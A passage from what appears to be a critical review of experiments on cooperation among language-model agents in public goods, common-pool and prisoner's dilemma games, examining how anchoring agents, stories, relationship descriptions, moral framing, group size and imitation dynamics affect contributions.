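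The claim that the agents failed to internalize a norm goes further. The models' weights never changed, so an agent in round 11 differed from a new one only in the summary it read, and that summary may have left the norm out. Hu and colleagues could have tested this by giving new agents a summary that recommended full contribution. If those agents also invested little, the problem would be that agents didn't follow the summary, rather than what earlier agents had learned.

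Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included a check of this kind in *NormGym*, which tests whether models can learn unfamiliar rules from a community. An agent spends 200 steps in a simulated place such as a café, where the other characters follow an arbitrary hidden rule and a red X marks anyone who breaks it. The agent then takes its final written belief about the rule into new episodes with the same rule. In another condition, the researchers tell GPT-5.6 Sol the rule directly, which separates failures to learn it from failures to follow it.

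The best model in *NormGym* completed its task without breaking the rule in 55.3 percent of the test episodes. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after being marked themselves, but learned little from watching others. This suggests that anchoring agents may have little influence, because they teach only by example and never react to what others do.

The eleventh round also changed the agents' incentives. With no later rounds, a contributed token returned only 0.3 tokens to its contributor, and the agents had no evidence that the strangers would be generous. An agent that had learned to contribute when others do would have good reason to hold back. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperate considerably more with fixed partners than with changing ones, while most of the open models it tested were either highly cooperative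 with both or more cooperative when partners changed. Generosity towards strangers may therefore show only that a model's choices depend little on who the other players are.

A fairer test would remove the anchoring agents halfway through a game and let the others continue with their history intact. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes identifying norms among artificial agents in a similar way, by removing their means of rewarding or punishing one another and checking whether the shared behaviour continues. Under the paper's definition, behaviour that stops can still have been a norm, because many norms last only as long as a community maintains them. An agent could therefore have followed a real norm and still failed the transfer test.

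The sample is also small, with three sessions per condition, so a non-significant result doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The researchers set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer whenever it reads the same prompt. Agents in an anonymous session start with equal wealth and read the same average, so they could make almost identical decisions throughout. The 972 agents therefore provide much less evidence than 972 independent agents would.

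The one positive result was that GPT-4.1 agents invested more in the transfer test if they had come from public games with two anchoring agents, with an interaction effect of 2.14 tokens. This could be chance, because the analysis had many combinations of conditions in which an effect might appear. Hu and colleagues instead attribute it to a persistent "strategic mask". But if they treat a return to selfishness as evidence of mere compliance and continued cooperation as evidence of a mask, no result could have counted as internalization. The result also conflicts with their argument that GPT-4.1's immediate return to self-interest confirmed that its generosity under scrutiny was feigned.

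### Counting words in the agents' reasoning

Hu and colleagues also counted words in the agents' written reasoning, which they analysed in Chinese. Groups with anchoring agents used fewer words about risk and self-interest, but about as many about cooperation and trust. They conclude that the agents had stopped worrying about risk without becoming more moral.

| Words per 100 characters | No anchoring agent | One | Two |
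|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 1.75 | 1.72 | 1.75 |
| Self-interest | 1.31 | 1.22 | 1.29 |
| Risk and fear | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Trust | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

These differences are tiny. The frequency of words about risk fell by 0.03 per 100 characters, less than a tenth of the standard deviation. Words about self-interest became less common with one anchoring agent, but nearly returned to their original frequency with two. The differences are statistically significant largely because the test seems to treat all 9,720 responses as independent, although each agent wrote ten of them and often received nearly the same prompt as its companions.

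The word lists are also a poor measure of motives. "Contribute" and "public" count as cooperation, while "earnings" and "wealth" count as self-interest, but an agent can hardly describe a public goods game without using these words, whatever it intends to do.

### Consistent contributors among people

Hu and colleagues contrast the agents with human moral learning, but they had no human participants. Some of the closest research on people is Weber and Murnighan's *Suckers or Saviors?* (2008), which examines players who contribute in every round. In two of its four studies, they looked for such players in data from earlier experiments. In the other two, they planted one in groups of four that played twenty rounds of a game in which players contributed either everything or nothing.

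In the first of these experiments, participants with a planted contributor contributed in 9.5 of the last 16 rounds, compared with 7.0 in the control groups. In the second, they contributed in about 11 rounds, compared with 4. Weber and Murnighan's explanation is that perceived norms change when people see one person contribute steadily and infer that cooperation is appropriate. Participants with a consistent contributor did perceive more cooperative norms in the second experiment, but the researchers measured this after the game, when people's own choices could already have influenced their answers.

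The experiments probably exaggerate the effect, because the researchers removed control groups in which someone had become a consistent contributor, or nearly so, without being planted. Such groups may have been cooperative to begin with. Restoring the one excluded group in the first experiment raises the control average from 7.0 to about 8.3. In the second, consistent contributors emerged in five of the nine control groups, and including all nine raises the average from 4 to about 8.9. Planted contributors still appear to help, but by roughly one or two rounds out of 16.

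One of the studies of existing data included some groups with the same return as in Hu and colleagues' game, 0.3 tokens to each player for every token contributed. In these groups, contributions were more frequent when a consistent contributor was present, but they weren't larger. The comparison isn't exact, since each contributed token returned a total of only 1.2 tokens to a group of four, compared with 3 tokens to a group of ten.

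People were also bad at recognizing who had influenced them. In some groups, the researchers described the planted contributor as a part-time secretary. These groups contributed in nearly 10 of the last 16 rounds, yet every participant ranked the secretary as the least influential member. If people can follow an example without realizing it, a lack of moral language in an agent's reasoning is weak evidence about why it cooperated.

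There is better evidence of people taking advantage of generous companions. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) placed 24 players in a network, each with five neighbours. A computer played four of the 24 positions and always contributed the maximum. People with two of these neighbours contributed more than people with none but less than people with one. Suri and Watts suggest that too much generosity invites free-riding, which they could see in the contributions. In Hu and colleagues' game, by contrast, the second anchoring agent raised the slope further.

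The generosity didn't spread either. People two steps away from the computer players gave slightly less than people in the same positions in networks without them. Each group in Hu and colleagues' experiment shared one pool, so the experiment can't show whether an anchoring agent would influence agents outside its group.

### Newer models with generous partners

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) shows that companions who give everything can also lead language model agents to contribute less. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions reach 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If not, a catastrophe destroys all their remaining units with a probability stated in the prompt. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

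The researchers grouped one model with five scripted partners and ran 50 games with each type of partner. The table shows the model's average total contribution.

| Model | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 2 | Partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
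| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna gave less when their partners were most generous than when their partners gave an equal share. This did not harm the group, because five partners who always give 4 units reach the target in six rounds on their own, and anything the model adds is wasted. By contrast, in Hu and colleagues' game every additional token still increases the group's wealth. The effect of a generous companion therefore depends on whether the group still benefits from what the others give.

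Even so, the models contributed something in every one of the 500 games, although the best response to partners who always gave 4 or always gave 0 was to contribute nothing. They may have needed a few rounds to see what their partners were doing, but this can't explain contributions made after the target had been reached. With partners who always gave 4, Grok added about 16 units after that point and Qwen about 8. The prompt didn't show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of these extra contributions.

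The study's title refers mainly to risk. All the models except Grok changed their contributions a lot depending on their partners, but barely at all when the probability of catastrophe changed. In single-model groups, every model except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed even when that probability was zero and there was nothing to protect. Claude and Gemini almost stopped contributing at zero risk when the prompt said that only their own final payoff mattered. When Huynh and colleagues asked which plan would earn more, Claude and Gemini almost always answered correctly for both low and high risk, yet they contributed about the same at both.

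Some of these models also act like anchoring agents without being scripted to. Groups of Qwen agents nearly always missed the target because, after nine rounds of equal shares, most of them gave nothing in the last round. When a Grok agent replaced one of them, the group succeeded in most games because Grok's large contributions made up for the shortfall. But most other models gave less as the number of Grok agents increased. In groups with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units.

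Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna all gave about 20 units when their companions were scripted to give a fair share. They gave about the same in groups of the same model, so the scripted companions may not have influenced them at all. These results therefore don't show that fair-share companions are a better choice of anchoring agent for a game with a target.

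## Stories, relationships and moral framing in the prompt

Some prompts include a story, describe the agent's friends and enemies, or present its choice as a moral one. In GovSim, abstract ethical prompts had less effect than explicit numbers. In other experiments, such prompts changed behaviour a great deal, but the effect often shrank when another player was selfish. Morally neutral changes to the text sometimes had equally large effects.

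### Bedtime stories

Großmann and colleagues told agents that their behaviour "is influenced by the following bedtime story your mother read to you", then added a story. Eight of the stories were about cooperation and two were nonsense. For comparison, some agents got no story, and others got only an instruction to maximize their own reward.

The agents, all running on Llama 3.1 70B, then played five rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 10 new tokens per round, and the program multiplied the contributed tokens by 1.5 and divided them equally among the players. The researchers ran 100 games with each prompt. The table shows the percentage of tokens that agents contributed when all of them had the same prompt, averaged over the stories of each kind. In the last column, one of the four players always gave nothing, and the percentage covers only the other three.

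| Prompt | 4 agents | 16 agents | 32 agents | 4 agents, one a free-rider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No story | 55 | 53 | 54 | 49 |
| Maximize your own reward | 48 | 38 | 51 | 50 |
| Nonsense stories | 69 | 74 | 72 | 60 |
| Cooperative stories | 86 | 92 | 90 | 61 |

In groups of four, the cooperative stories raised contributions from 55 to 86 percent, but nonsense stories also raised them to 69 percent. Nearly half of the increase therefore didn't depend on a cooperative message. The prompts with stories also included a sentence about the agent's mother, and that sentence might make a model more generous by itself. A summary of the *Odyssey*, one of the cooperative stories, did no better than a nonsense story about a plumber.

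The two most effective stories were European folktales. The theme of one is that every contribution matters, which is close to an instruction in a game about contributions. In a later version of the paper, Großmann and colleagues report preliminary tests in which the words of a cooperative story still had an effect without the narrative, but a weaker one.

The effect was at least as strong in larger groups, even though a contributed token returned less than 0.05 tokens to its giver in a group of 32, compared with 0.375 in a group of four. Agents gave about the same share in both group sizes, so they were probably not giving much weight to what they lost by contributing.

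A single free-rider did far more damage, cutting the cooperative stories' advantage over nonsense stories from 17 percentage points to 1. Agents saw only the group's total and their own payoff, so they couldn't tell that one player was responsible for the shortfall. Two cooperative stories still clearly outperformed the nonsense stories, but one about teamwork fell from 91 to 55 percent, below both nonsense stories.

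Großmann and colleagues also ran 400 games in which each of the four agents got a random prompt from the set of twelve. Agents told to maximize their own reward earned the most, about 91 tokens over the game, while those given the most effective folktale earned about 64. The researchers conclude that giving agents different stories reverses the effect and reduces collaboration.

The payoffs suggest otherwise. If agents contribute a share $s$ of their tokens, their average earnings over five rounds are

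$$\bar{\pi} = 50 + 25s$$

In groups with mixed prompts, earnings averaged 69.4 tokens across the twelve prompts, which means agents contributed about 77 percent. In groups that shared a prompt, the average contribution across the same twelve was 78 percent. Mixing the prompts therefore had little effect on how much the agents gave, though it changed who benefited.

The individual payoffs also indicate that the stories kept influencing the agents that read them. Agents with the most effective folktale must still have given more than 90 percent of their tokens, while those told to maximize their reward gave less than a fifth. The reward-maximizers had given about half when playing only with each other. Because the agents that read stories kept contributing, they were easy to exploit. A reward-maximizer playing with them earned 91 tokens, compared with the 75 that each player gets when everyone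 contributes everything.

In the later version, agents could divide their tokens between a pool shared by all four players and a pool shared with only one other player. Cooperative stories again raised contributions, mostly to the larger pool. Both pools had the same multiplier, so choosing the larger one spread the gains among more players without increasing the total. This test had only 10 games per shared story.

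### Friends and enemies at the lake

*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) returned to the GovSim fishery and added a description of the fishermen's relationships. For example, John's prompt might give his attitude towards Kate as 1, on a scale from −1 for hostility and resentment to 1 for kindness and affection. Other versions gave scores for trust (how far an agent believes what another says) or influence (how it responds to another's proposals). The scores were always mutual and visible to everyone, and they contained no information about how many fish to catch.

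The researchers tested four models in groups of three or five agents and ran each condition five times. They combined GovSim's usual measures into a score out of 100, with three quarters of the weight on survival and avoiding over-usage. The table shows how much higher groups of three scored when all their relations were positive than when all were negative.

| Model | Attitude | Trust | Influence |
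|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +81.4 | +80.7 | +82.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +68.4 | +39.0 | +78.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +36.8 | +36.5 | +38.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | +24.7 | +50.2 | −21.1 |

Three agents that split the whole lake equally in the first month would score about 17 if the metric counted all their catches as excessive, so GPT-4.1's differences are almost as large as the scale allows. Agents with positive relations did better by more than chance would easily explain in ten of the twelve comparisons. The exceptions were Qwen's results for attitude and influence, where the direction of the difference is uncertain.

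The ranking of the three relations varied across models. Influence produced the largest difference for GPT-4.1 mini and the only negative difference for Qwen. For GPT-4.1 and Llama, it hardly mattered which relation the prompt described.

These comparisons also overstate the benefit of friendship. With five agents, GPT-4.1 scored about the same with entirely positive relations as with no description of relations, so most of its 80-point difference probably arose because hostility lowered the score, rather than because friendship raised it. Llama improved substantially in several configurations, and the other two models had both gains and losses. Attitude was the safest choice because its worst loss was the smallest.

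In 11 of 12 comparisons in groups of three, even agents told that they were neutral towards one another scored lower than agents told nothing about their relationships. A developer who compared only friendly and neutral prompts could therefore credit friendship with an improvement that only reversed harm caused by the added text.

In the groups of five, the prompt described four relations, arranged as a chain, a star or a tree, but all five agents could still talk to each other. With Llama and positive influence, the gain over a prompt with no description was 41.0 points for the chain, 27.2 for the star and 0.3 for the tree. Some of this may be chance, because five runs leave a lot of uncertainty. In the groups of three, Llama's confidence intervals were nearly 60 points wide.

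The description of relations, like the bedtime prompt, came with an instruction to use it. Agents were told to make all their decisions "considering the attitudes among all of you". *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a set of standards for experiments with groups of language models, allows experimenters to include an anchor but not to tell the model to pay attention to it. By that standard, both experiments partly measure whether models follow instructions.

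Shen and colleagues describe the effect of positive relations as pressure to converge, but converging doesn't necessarily lead to a good decision. In a separate experiment, three open models debated multiple-choice questions. When the models were told to respond positively to one another's recommendations, instead of negatively, the share of initial disagreements that ended in unanimous agreement rose from 33.8 to 76.9 percent. But the share of those agreements that were correct fell from 66.9 to 58.4 percent. Fishermen who get on well may similarly agree on a catch that is too high, since the prompt doesn't include the right figure.

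### Contracts, privacy and pollution

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoralSim, a simulation in which doing the right thing costs money. In one scenario, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings honestly. In another, two AI companies can train on private data, and in a third, two makers of a supposedly safe household cleaner can cut corners. A neutral version has no moral context. The prompts don't give the agent a goal.

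Each context has a prisoner's dilemma version and a public goods game version. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. For example, if 88 customers want the cleaner, two honest companies get 44 customers each. A company that alone uses the harmful formula gets 66 and leaves its rival with 22. If both use it, journalists find out and each company gets 30.

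The researchers tested nine models against scripted partners that always cooperated or always defected. In half of the configurations, the agent would go bankrupt if its income fell below 20. They ran each configuration with five random seeds, for a total of 160 runs per model. The table shows the average percentage of moral choices, or of the full contribution, in the neutral and moral versions.

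| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, neutral → moral | Public goods game, neutral → moral |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 → 57 | 32 → 95 |
| GPT-4o | 8 → 50 | 32 → 86 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 → 38 | 47 → 74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 → 24 | 24 → 73 |
| o3-mini | 33 → 16 | 7 → 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 → 5 | 34 → 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 → 13 | 3 → 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 → 1 | 0 → 15 |

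Backmann and colleagues found that moral context made every model more cooperative on average across the two games. The average increase was about 40 percentage points in the public goods game but only 9 in the prisoner's dilemma. In the moral versions of the prisoner's dilemma, o3-mini cooperated half as often, although its results varied so much between seeds that this could be chance.

One possible reason is that the public goods prompts contain a number. For instance, the agent playing the cleaner company reads that it needs to pay 93 this month to make its products safe, so it can do the right thing by repeating that figure. The prisoner's dilemma prompts don't include one. This comparison can't isolate the number's effect, because the games also differ in other ways. Players can contribute part of the amount in the public goods game but not in the prisoner's dilemma, and Backmann and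 colleagues suggest that listing the unethical action as an option may make it seem acceptable.

The moral versions of the public goods game are also not social dilemmas in the usual sense, because the pool isn't multiplied. If both partners pay in everything, they end up with the same total as if neither had paid anything. A high score shows that a model keeps a promise or meets a stated requirement, but it is little evidence of whether the model would protect a resource that the group's income depends on.

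Moral context had less effect when cooperation looked dangerous or one-sided. In the contract version of the public goods game, DeepSeek-R1 reported all its earnings when its partner did the same, but only about 9 percent when its partner reported nothing. In the cleaner version, with a partner that always paid in full, its contributions fell from 88 to 6 percent when the prompt mentioned bankruptcy. That danger was mostly imaginary. With the budgets in the published example, 93 and 78, two companies that paid in full would each have 85.5 left, far above the limit of 20.

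### The same choice in other words

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares two wordings of a choice with the same consequences. In both versions, every living person must choose A or B. Those who choose A survive regardless, while those who choose B die if fewer than half of people choose it. One version includes the sentence "If you choose option A, you will survive." The other omits this sentence and adds that everyone survives if more than half choose B.

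The researchers gave each version 20 times to 82 models from 11 families. The models chose B in 4.3 percent of trials with the first wording and 68.8 percent with the second. Mistral's models rose from 0 to 100 percent. DeepSeek's rose from 25 to 35 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference.

Wang and Zhang's description of B as the cooperative choice is debatable. If everyone makes the selfish choice, A, nobody dies, while choosing B is risky and helps only other people who have also chosen B. In a fishery, by contrast, the harm comes from everybody making the selfish choice. The experiment shows how strongly wording can affect models, but not that cooperative wording would save a shared resource.

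Reasoning may reduce this effect. Models without visible reasoning chose B 5 percent of the time with the first wording and 81 percent with the second. Models with visible reasoning chose it 0.3 percent and 25 percent of the time, respectively. The two groups contained different models, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

Wording can also matter less than layout. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. They described the game in neutral terms, as a matter of risk, or as a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other player. The largest difference in cooperation between these descriptions ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points across models.

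They then kept the description fixed and changed the format of the agent's persona, a competitive player trying to maximize its payoff. Presenting nearly the same content as sentences, a bulleted list or a table changed cooperation by up to 78 points. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98 percent of rounds when its persona was written in sentences and 23 percent when it was a list. An experimenter who adds a moral paragraph and sees cooperation rise by 20 points would therefore need to test an equally long paragraph without moral content and a rearranged version of the prompt. Großmann and colleagues' nonsense stories are a useful control for this reason.

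*The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) found that the story around a task affected behaviour more than the agent's assigned persona did, even when the prompt specified how often to take certain actions. It recommends personas that name concrete actions instead of abstract dispositions.

### When a prompt changes nothing

In *Framing the commons*, Ghadjari, Saidi and colleagues (2026) had agents choose a water policy for a river basin that six firms share. One policy let firms trade water and expand, and the other set tighter limits in the dry season. The agents discussed the options for four rounds before stating their final positions. All eight discussions ended unanimously, seven of them in favour of the more flexible policy.

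Three of those seven were ordinary discussions between company experts. In two more, the moderator warned of water shortages, crop losses and rising pumping costs, and in another the moderator raised the possibility of a tragedy of the commons. The agents took the warnings seriously but argued that trading and new technology would solve the problem. In the seventh, the speakers were landowners who wanted quick returns. Only landowners who cared about the long-term condition of the land chose the limits.

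Ghadjari and colleagues conclude that an agent's role matters more than the information it receives. That is plausible, but an agent in the successful role is told to care about the future of the basin, which is close to an outright instruction to act for the collective. The evidence is also thin, because all the agents ran on one family of models and only one of the eight discussions included the successful role. If the roles made no difference and one discussion was going to end differently anyway, there was a one in eight chance that it would be this one.

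The failed warnings are harder to interpret. They might show that the agents' decision is robust, or just that the agents began with such a strong preference for flexibility that even a useful warning couldn't overcome it. Suppose a warning multiplies a group's odds of choosing the limits by seven. A group that had a 50 percent chance of choosing them would rise to about 88 percent, but a group that had a 1 percent chance would rise to only about 7 percent. In the second case, three discussions with the warning would all favour flexibility about four times in five. To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers could make the flexible policy less attractive until discussions without a warning split about evenly, and then add the warning.

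The agents chose between two policies but never withdrew any water, so their preference for flexibility isn't evidence of overuse. The study also can't show whether trading would have protected the river.

The same problem affects tests that seem to show that rewording has little effect. Backmann and colleagues paraphrased two of their prompts three times each, and the morality scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed by only 1.8 percentage points on average. But both models scored 100 percent on one of the original prompts. On the other, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 2 percent and GPT-4o scored 75 percent, the only one of the four scores with much room to change in either direction. Similarly, GPT-5.2 cooperated 98 percent of the time with the persona that Ye and colleagues used to compare descriptions of the game, so moral language could hardly have raised its cooperation.

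A strong starting preference may also come from what a model has read about these experiments. *The PIMMUR Principles* tested whether six frontier models could infer the purpose of published studies from their instructions. For public goods and common-pool studies, the models inferred it correctly about 91 percent of the time. A model that recognizes the game may give the answer it associates with that game, whatever story or moral appeal the experimenter has added.

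## Instructions to be collective or selfish in large groups

The agents that read stories or descriptions of friendship made a new decision in every round and played in groups of at most 32. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler prompt, which told models to be either collective or selfish, in groups of 4 to 256. It also simulated what happens when users can drop an instruction that earns them too little. In a common-pool game, the collective instruction remained competitive in groups of four, but in groups of 64 most users abandoned it and the group lost most of its possible income.

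### Strategies written in advance

The models in this experiment write strategies instead of choosing individual moves. Each model receives the rules of a game and an instruction to design a strategy with a certain attitude. It describes the strategy in words, then turns the description into a short program that returns "cooperate" or "defect" based on what has happened so far. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, and collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game.

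This makes it practical to simulate large groups. If 256 agents each consulted a model in all 20 rounds, a single game would take 5,120 calls. Once the programs exist, a game takes none, and the researchers could run all their simulations within hours. Anyone can also read a program before letting it act. The method grew out of *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), which used the two-player prisoner's dilemma. In that game, a player can punish the other for cheating by withholding cooperation, but in a large group doing so hurts everyone.

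The programs can respond to other players but can't communicate with them, and the model can't revise a strategy that is going badly. The instruction affects the model only while it writes the programs, so the experiment can't show whether its effect would fade over many rounds, as the cooperative default did for people.

A typical collective strategy from GPT for the public goods game starts by cooperating and continues as long as at least half the group cooperated in the previous round. Otherwise it defects. If everyone uses this strategy, cooperation never recovers after even one round in which fewer than half the group cooperates, because each agent waits for the others to cooperate first. A typical collective strategy from Claude still cooperates a quarter of the time when nobody else does, which gives the group a chance to start cooperating again.

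### A resource that needs two thirds of the group

In the common-pool game, $n$ agents share a resource that starts at its capacity of $4n$ units. If the stock is $S$, an agent that holds back takes $S/2n$ and an agent that extracts intensively takes twice as much. When $c$ agents hold back, the amount left over is

$$S' = S \cdot \frac{c}{2n}$$

and it then grows, up to the capacity, to

$$S_{\text{next}} = S' + 2S'\left(1-\frac{S'}{4n}\right)$$

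Four agents start with 16 units. If they all hold back, they take 2 each, and the remaining 8 units grow back to 16. If one extracts intensively, it gets 4 while the others still get 2 each, and the remaining 6 units grow to only 13.5. If all four extract intensively, they get 4 each and leave nothing for the other 19 rounds.

The stock lasts only if more than two thirds of the group keep holding back. If a fraction $x$ of the group holds back, $x/2$ of the stock is left. When the stock is low, what is left almost triples, to about $3x/2$ of the previous stock, so $3x/2$ has to be greater than 1.

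The gain from cheating grows with group size, even though that threshold stays the same. Suppose one agent always extracts intensively while the others always hold back. In a group of four, it earns about 46 units over 20 rounds, compared with 40 if it had held back too. In a group of 64, it earns about 79, because one agent hardly affects such a large stock.

### What the instruction changed

Willis and colleagues compared the strategies by running them against every possible sequence of opponents' choices in a short four-player game. The table shows how often the strategies held back in the common-pool game.

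| Model | Collective | Selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 33% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 15% |

All three models followed the instruction to some extent, and GPT responded most strongly. However, these rates are a poor guide to how a group will do, because many of the sequences involve very greedy opponents. For example, an agent could hold back in the first round and afterwards only if all three opponents have just done so. It would hold back in only a quarter of the possible situations after the first round, yet four such agents would never overuse the resource.

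Something like this may explain why Gemini does well in groups of four despite its low rates, even when its agents are selfish. Willis and colleagues point to the first round, in which Gemini's selfish strategies were much more likely to cooperate than those of the other models.

The choice of word mattered too. Each prompt for the collective attitude used one of four words, "altruistic", "benevolent", "collective" or "prosocial", and each prompt for the selfish attitude used one of four words with that meaning. In the common-pool game, strategies written for the word "collective" were closer to the selfish strategies than to those written for its three synonyms. This happened with all three models, but not with any other word or in any other game. A developer who tested only "collective" would probably have underestimated how much such instructions can help preserve a shared resource.

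The first version of the paper, from February 2026, used an older set of models and the word "exploitative" instead of "selfish". Its printed prompt tells all agents, even exploitative ones, to "align with the collective mindset". If the models received that line, it may have weakened the exploitative instruction. The later prompt removes the contradiction. The first version also tested a differently worded prompt for the public goods game, which clearly shifted the strategies of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B but had less effect on the other four models.

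### From four agents to 64

Willis and colleagues then formed groups from a single model's strategies and varied how many members were collective. Gemini's strategies succeeded in groups of four but not in larger ones. With 64 agents, even a group with only collective strategies reached only half of the possible welfare.

One likely reason is that a large group almost always contains a few bad strategies. If 5 percent of a model's collective strategies began by extracting intensively, about 81 percent of groups of four would contain none of them, compared with less than 4 percent of groups of 64. Strategies that respond to any overuse by extracting more could therefore do well in small groups and ruin nearly every large one. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but they could by removing the strategies that start by extracting intensively.

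Larger groups also did worse in the common-pool game in the February version, although all-collective groups of Claude agents got the best possible result at every size. When most members were exploitative, the older Llama and Mistral models did better than Claude, Gemini and GPT. Mistral 7B wrote much the same strategies whichever attitude it was given, so the older models' better results don't necessarily show good judgment.

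Group size can also matter because information may reach too few agents in a large group. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, studied a game in which agents decide whether to give to a partner and can hear gossip about partners who kept everything. The gossip led to ten refusals to give in a group of 8 agents, but reached none of the 945 decisions in a group of 64. The agents' attitudes had not changed, but each report reached only a few agents, who were unlikely to meet the partner it described. This can't explain Gemini's decline, because the strategies in Willis and colleagues' experiment always receive the number of opponents who cooperated.

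Wu and Xiao also found that population size made no detectable difference to the decision when a prompt gave only the number of participants who had reported a partner, but it did when the prompt also gave the percentage. An agent in a large commons might also respond differently to "six agents took too much" and "9 percent took too much".

### Too much cooperation

A collective instruction can also make agents cooperate more than is useful. In Willis and colleagues' threshold game, each agent either contributes 1 unit towards preventing a disaster or keeps it. If at least half the group contributes, everyone receives 2 units. A group of four does best when exactly two agents contribute, since the contributors end up with 2 units each and the others with 3. If all four contribute, each ends up with only 2, because the two extra contributions don't increase what anyone receives.

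In the February version, groups of Claude and Gemini agents did best when only about half of their members were collective. Groups with a larger share of collective members wasted more payments, much as Grok did in Huynh and colleagues' experiment when it kept contributing after its group had reached the target.

The agents can't agree on who should pay, but they could pay at random. If each agent paid with a probability of about 0.63, a group of 64 would earn an average of about 2.35 units per agent per round, close to the maximum of 2.5. A group of four could earn at most about 2.15 this way, because the number of payers varies more relative to group size. So this game should, if anything, be easier for large groups.

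But Claude and Gemini did worse as groups grew, and GPT-5 Mini did extremely badly with 16 or more agents. Some of its strategies assumed that players would follow a rota, with even-numbered players contributing in even-numbered rounds, for example, although the prompt had ruled this out. These strategies then stopped contributing in order to punish players who had missed their turns, even though those players didn't know about the rota.

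### When users copy what pays

So far, the experimenters decided which agents were collective. In practice, users choose a model and tell it what to do, and may change their minds if others are earning more. Earlier work had studied this kind of pressure in two-player games, including *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), where agents could donate to one another. Willis and colleagues simulated it for groups:

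1. Users start out evenly divided among the combinations of model and attitude, and each gets a strategy from the matching set.
2. The program puts users into random groups of 4 or 64, and everyone plays four games.
3. Users compare their earnings with someone else's and may switch to that user's model and attitude.
4. The new population plays again, and the process repeats over many generations.

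In the later version of the paper, the rule for copying behaves like

$$P(\text{copy}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\pi_{\text{other}}-\pi_{\text{own}})}}$$

where the two values of $\pi$ are the users' earnings. If $\beta$ is close to zero, users copy about half the time, whatever the other person earned. If it is very large, they copy anyone who earned even slightly more. The main simulations set $\beta$ to 1.

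The table shows the results for the common-pool game. Welfare is the group's income, scaled from 0 percent (the worst possible result) to 100 percent (the best).

| Simulation | Groups of 4: collective users | Welfare | Groups of 64: collective users | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |
| 16 games per generation | 54% | 90% | 20% | 14% |
| Weaker copying ($\beta=0.25$) | 61% | 83% | 36% | 24% |
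| Stronger copying ($\beta=4$) | 12% | 94% | 6% | 8% |

In groups of four, the share of collective users rose only slightly from the initial 50 percent. In groups of 64, most users switched to selfish instructions and the group lost most of its potential income.

The bottom row shows that selfish instructions can still lead to high welfare. With stronger copying, only 12 percent of users in the groups of four were still collective, but welfare was higher than in any other simulation. By then, 87 percent of users had a selfish Gemini agent, and these agents manage the resource well in groups of that size. In groups of 64, a selfish majority did very badly whichever model it used.

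The February version, which used older models and a different copying rule, supports the main finding. In each generation, the 64 most successful of 512 users kept their setup, and the rest copied other users in proportion to what those users had earned. In the common-pool game, a collective setup came out ahead in all 100 simulations with groups of four and in none with groups of 64.

Collective users fared worse in the other two games. In the simulations with 16 games per generation, their share ended at 40 percent in the public goods game with groups of four and 10 percent with groups of 64. In the threshold game, it ended at 19 and 9 percent. Part of the drop in the public goods game comes from the payoffs. The pool doubles regardless of group size, so a contributor gets back half of what they give in a group of four but only about 3 percent in a group of 64.

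### Why small groups protect cooperation

A simplified population makes the effect of group size easier to see. Suppose that half of the users always hold back in the common-pool game, the other half always extract intensively, and the groups form at random. Over 20 rounds, their average earnings would be:

| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Always hold back | 16.4 | about 7 |
| Always extract intensively | 13.3 | about 13 |

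Within any one group, the greedy users earn twice as much as the restrained ones. But some groups of four happen to consist mostly of restrained users, and these groups earn far more than the rest. Restrained users are more likely to be in them, partly because each one makes up a quarter of its own group. On average, restrained users therefore earn more than greedy ones, and others copy them. Groups of 64 vary less by chance, so nearly every one is about half greedy and exhausts its resource, and the greedy users get more of it before it runs out. Willis and colleagues explain this by group selection, the biologists' term for the advantage of belonging to a successful group.

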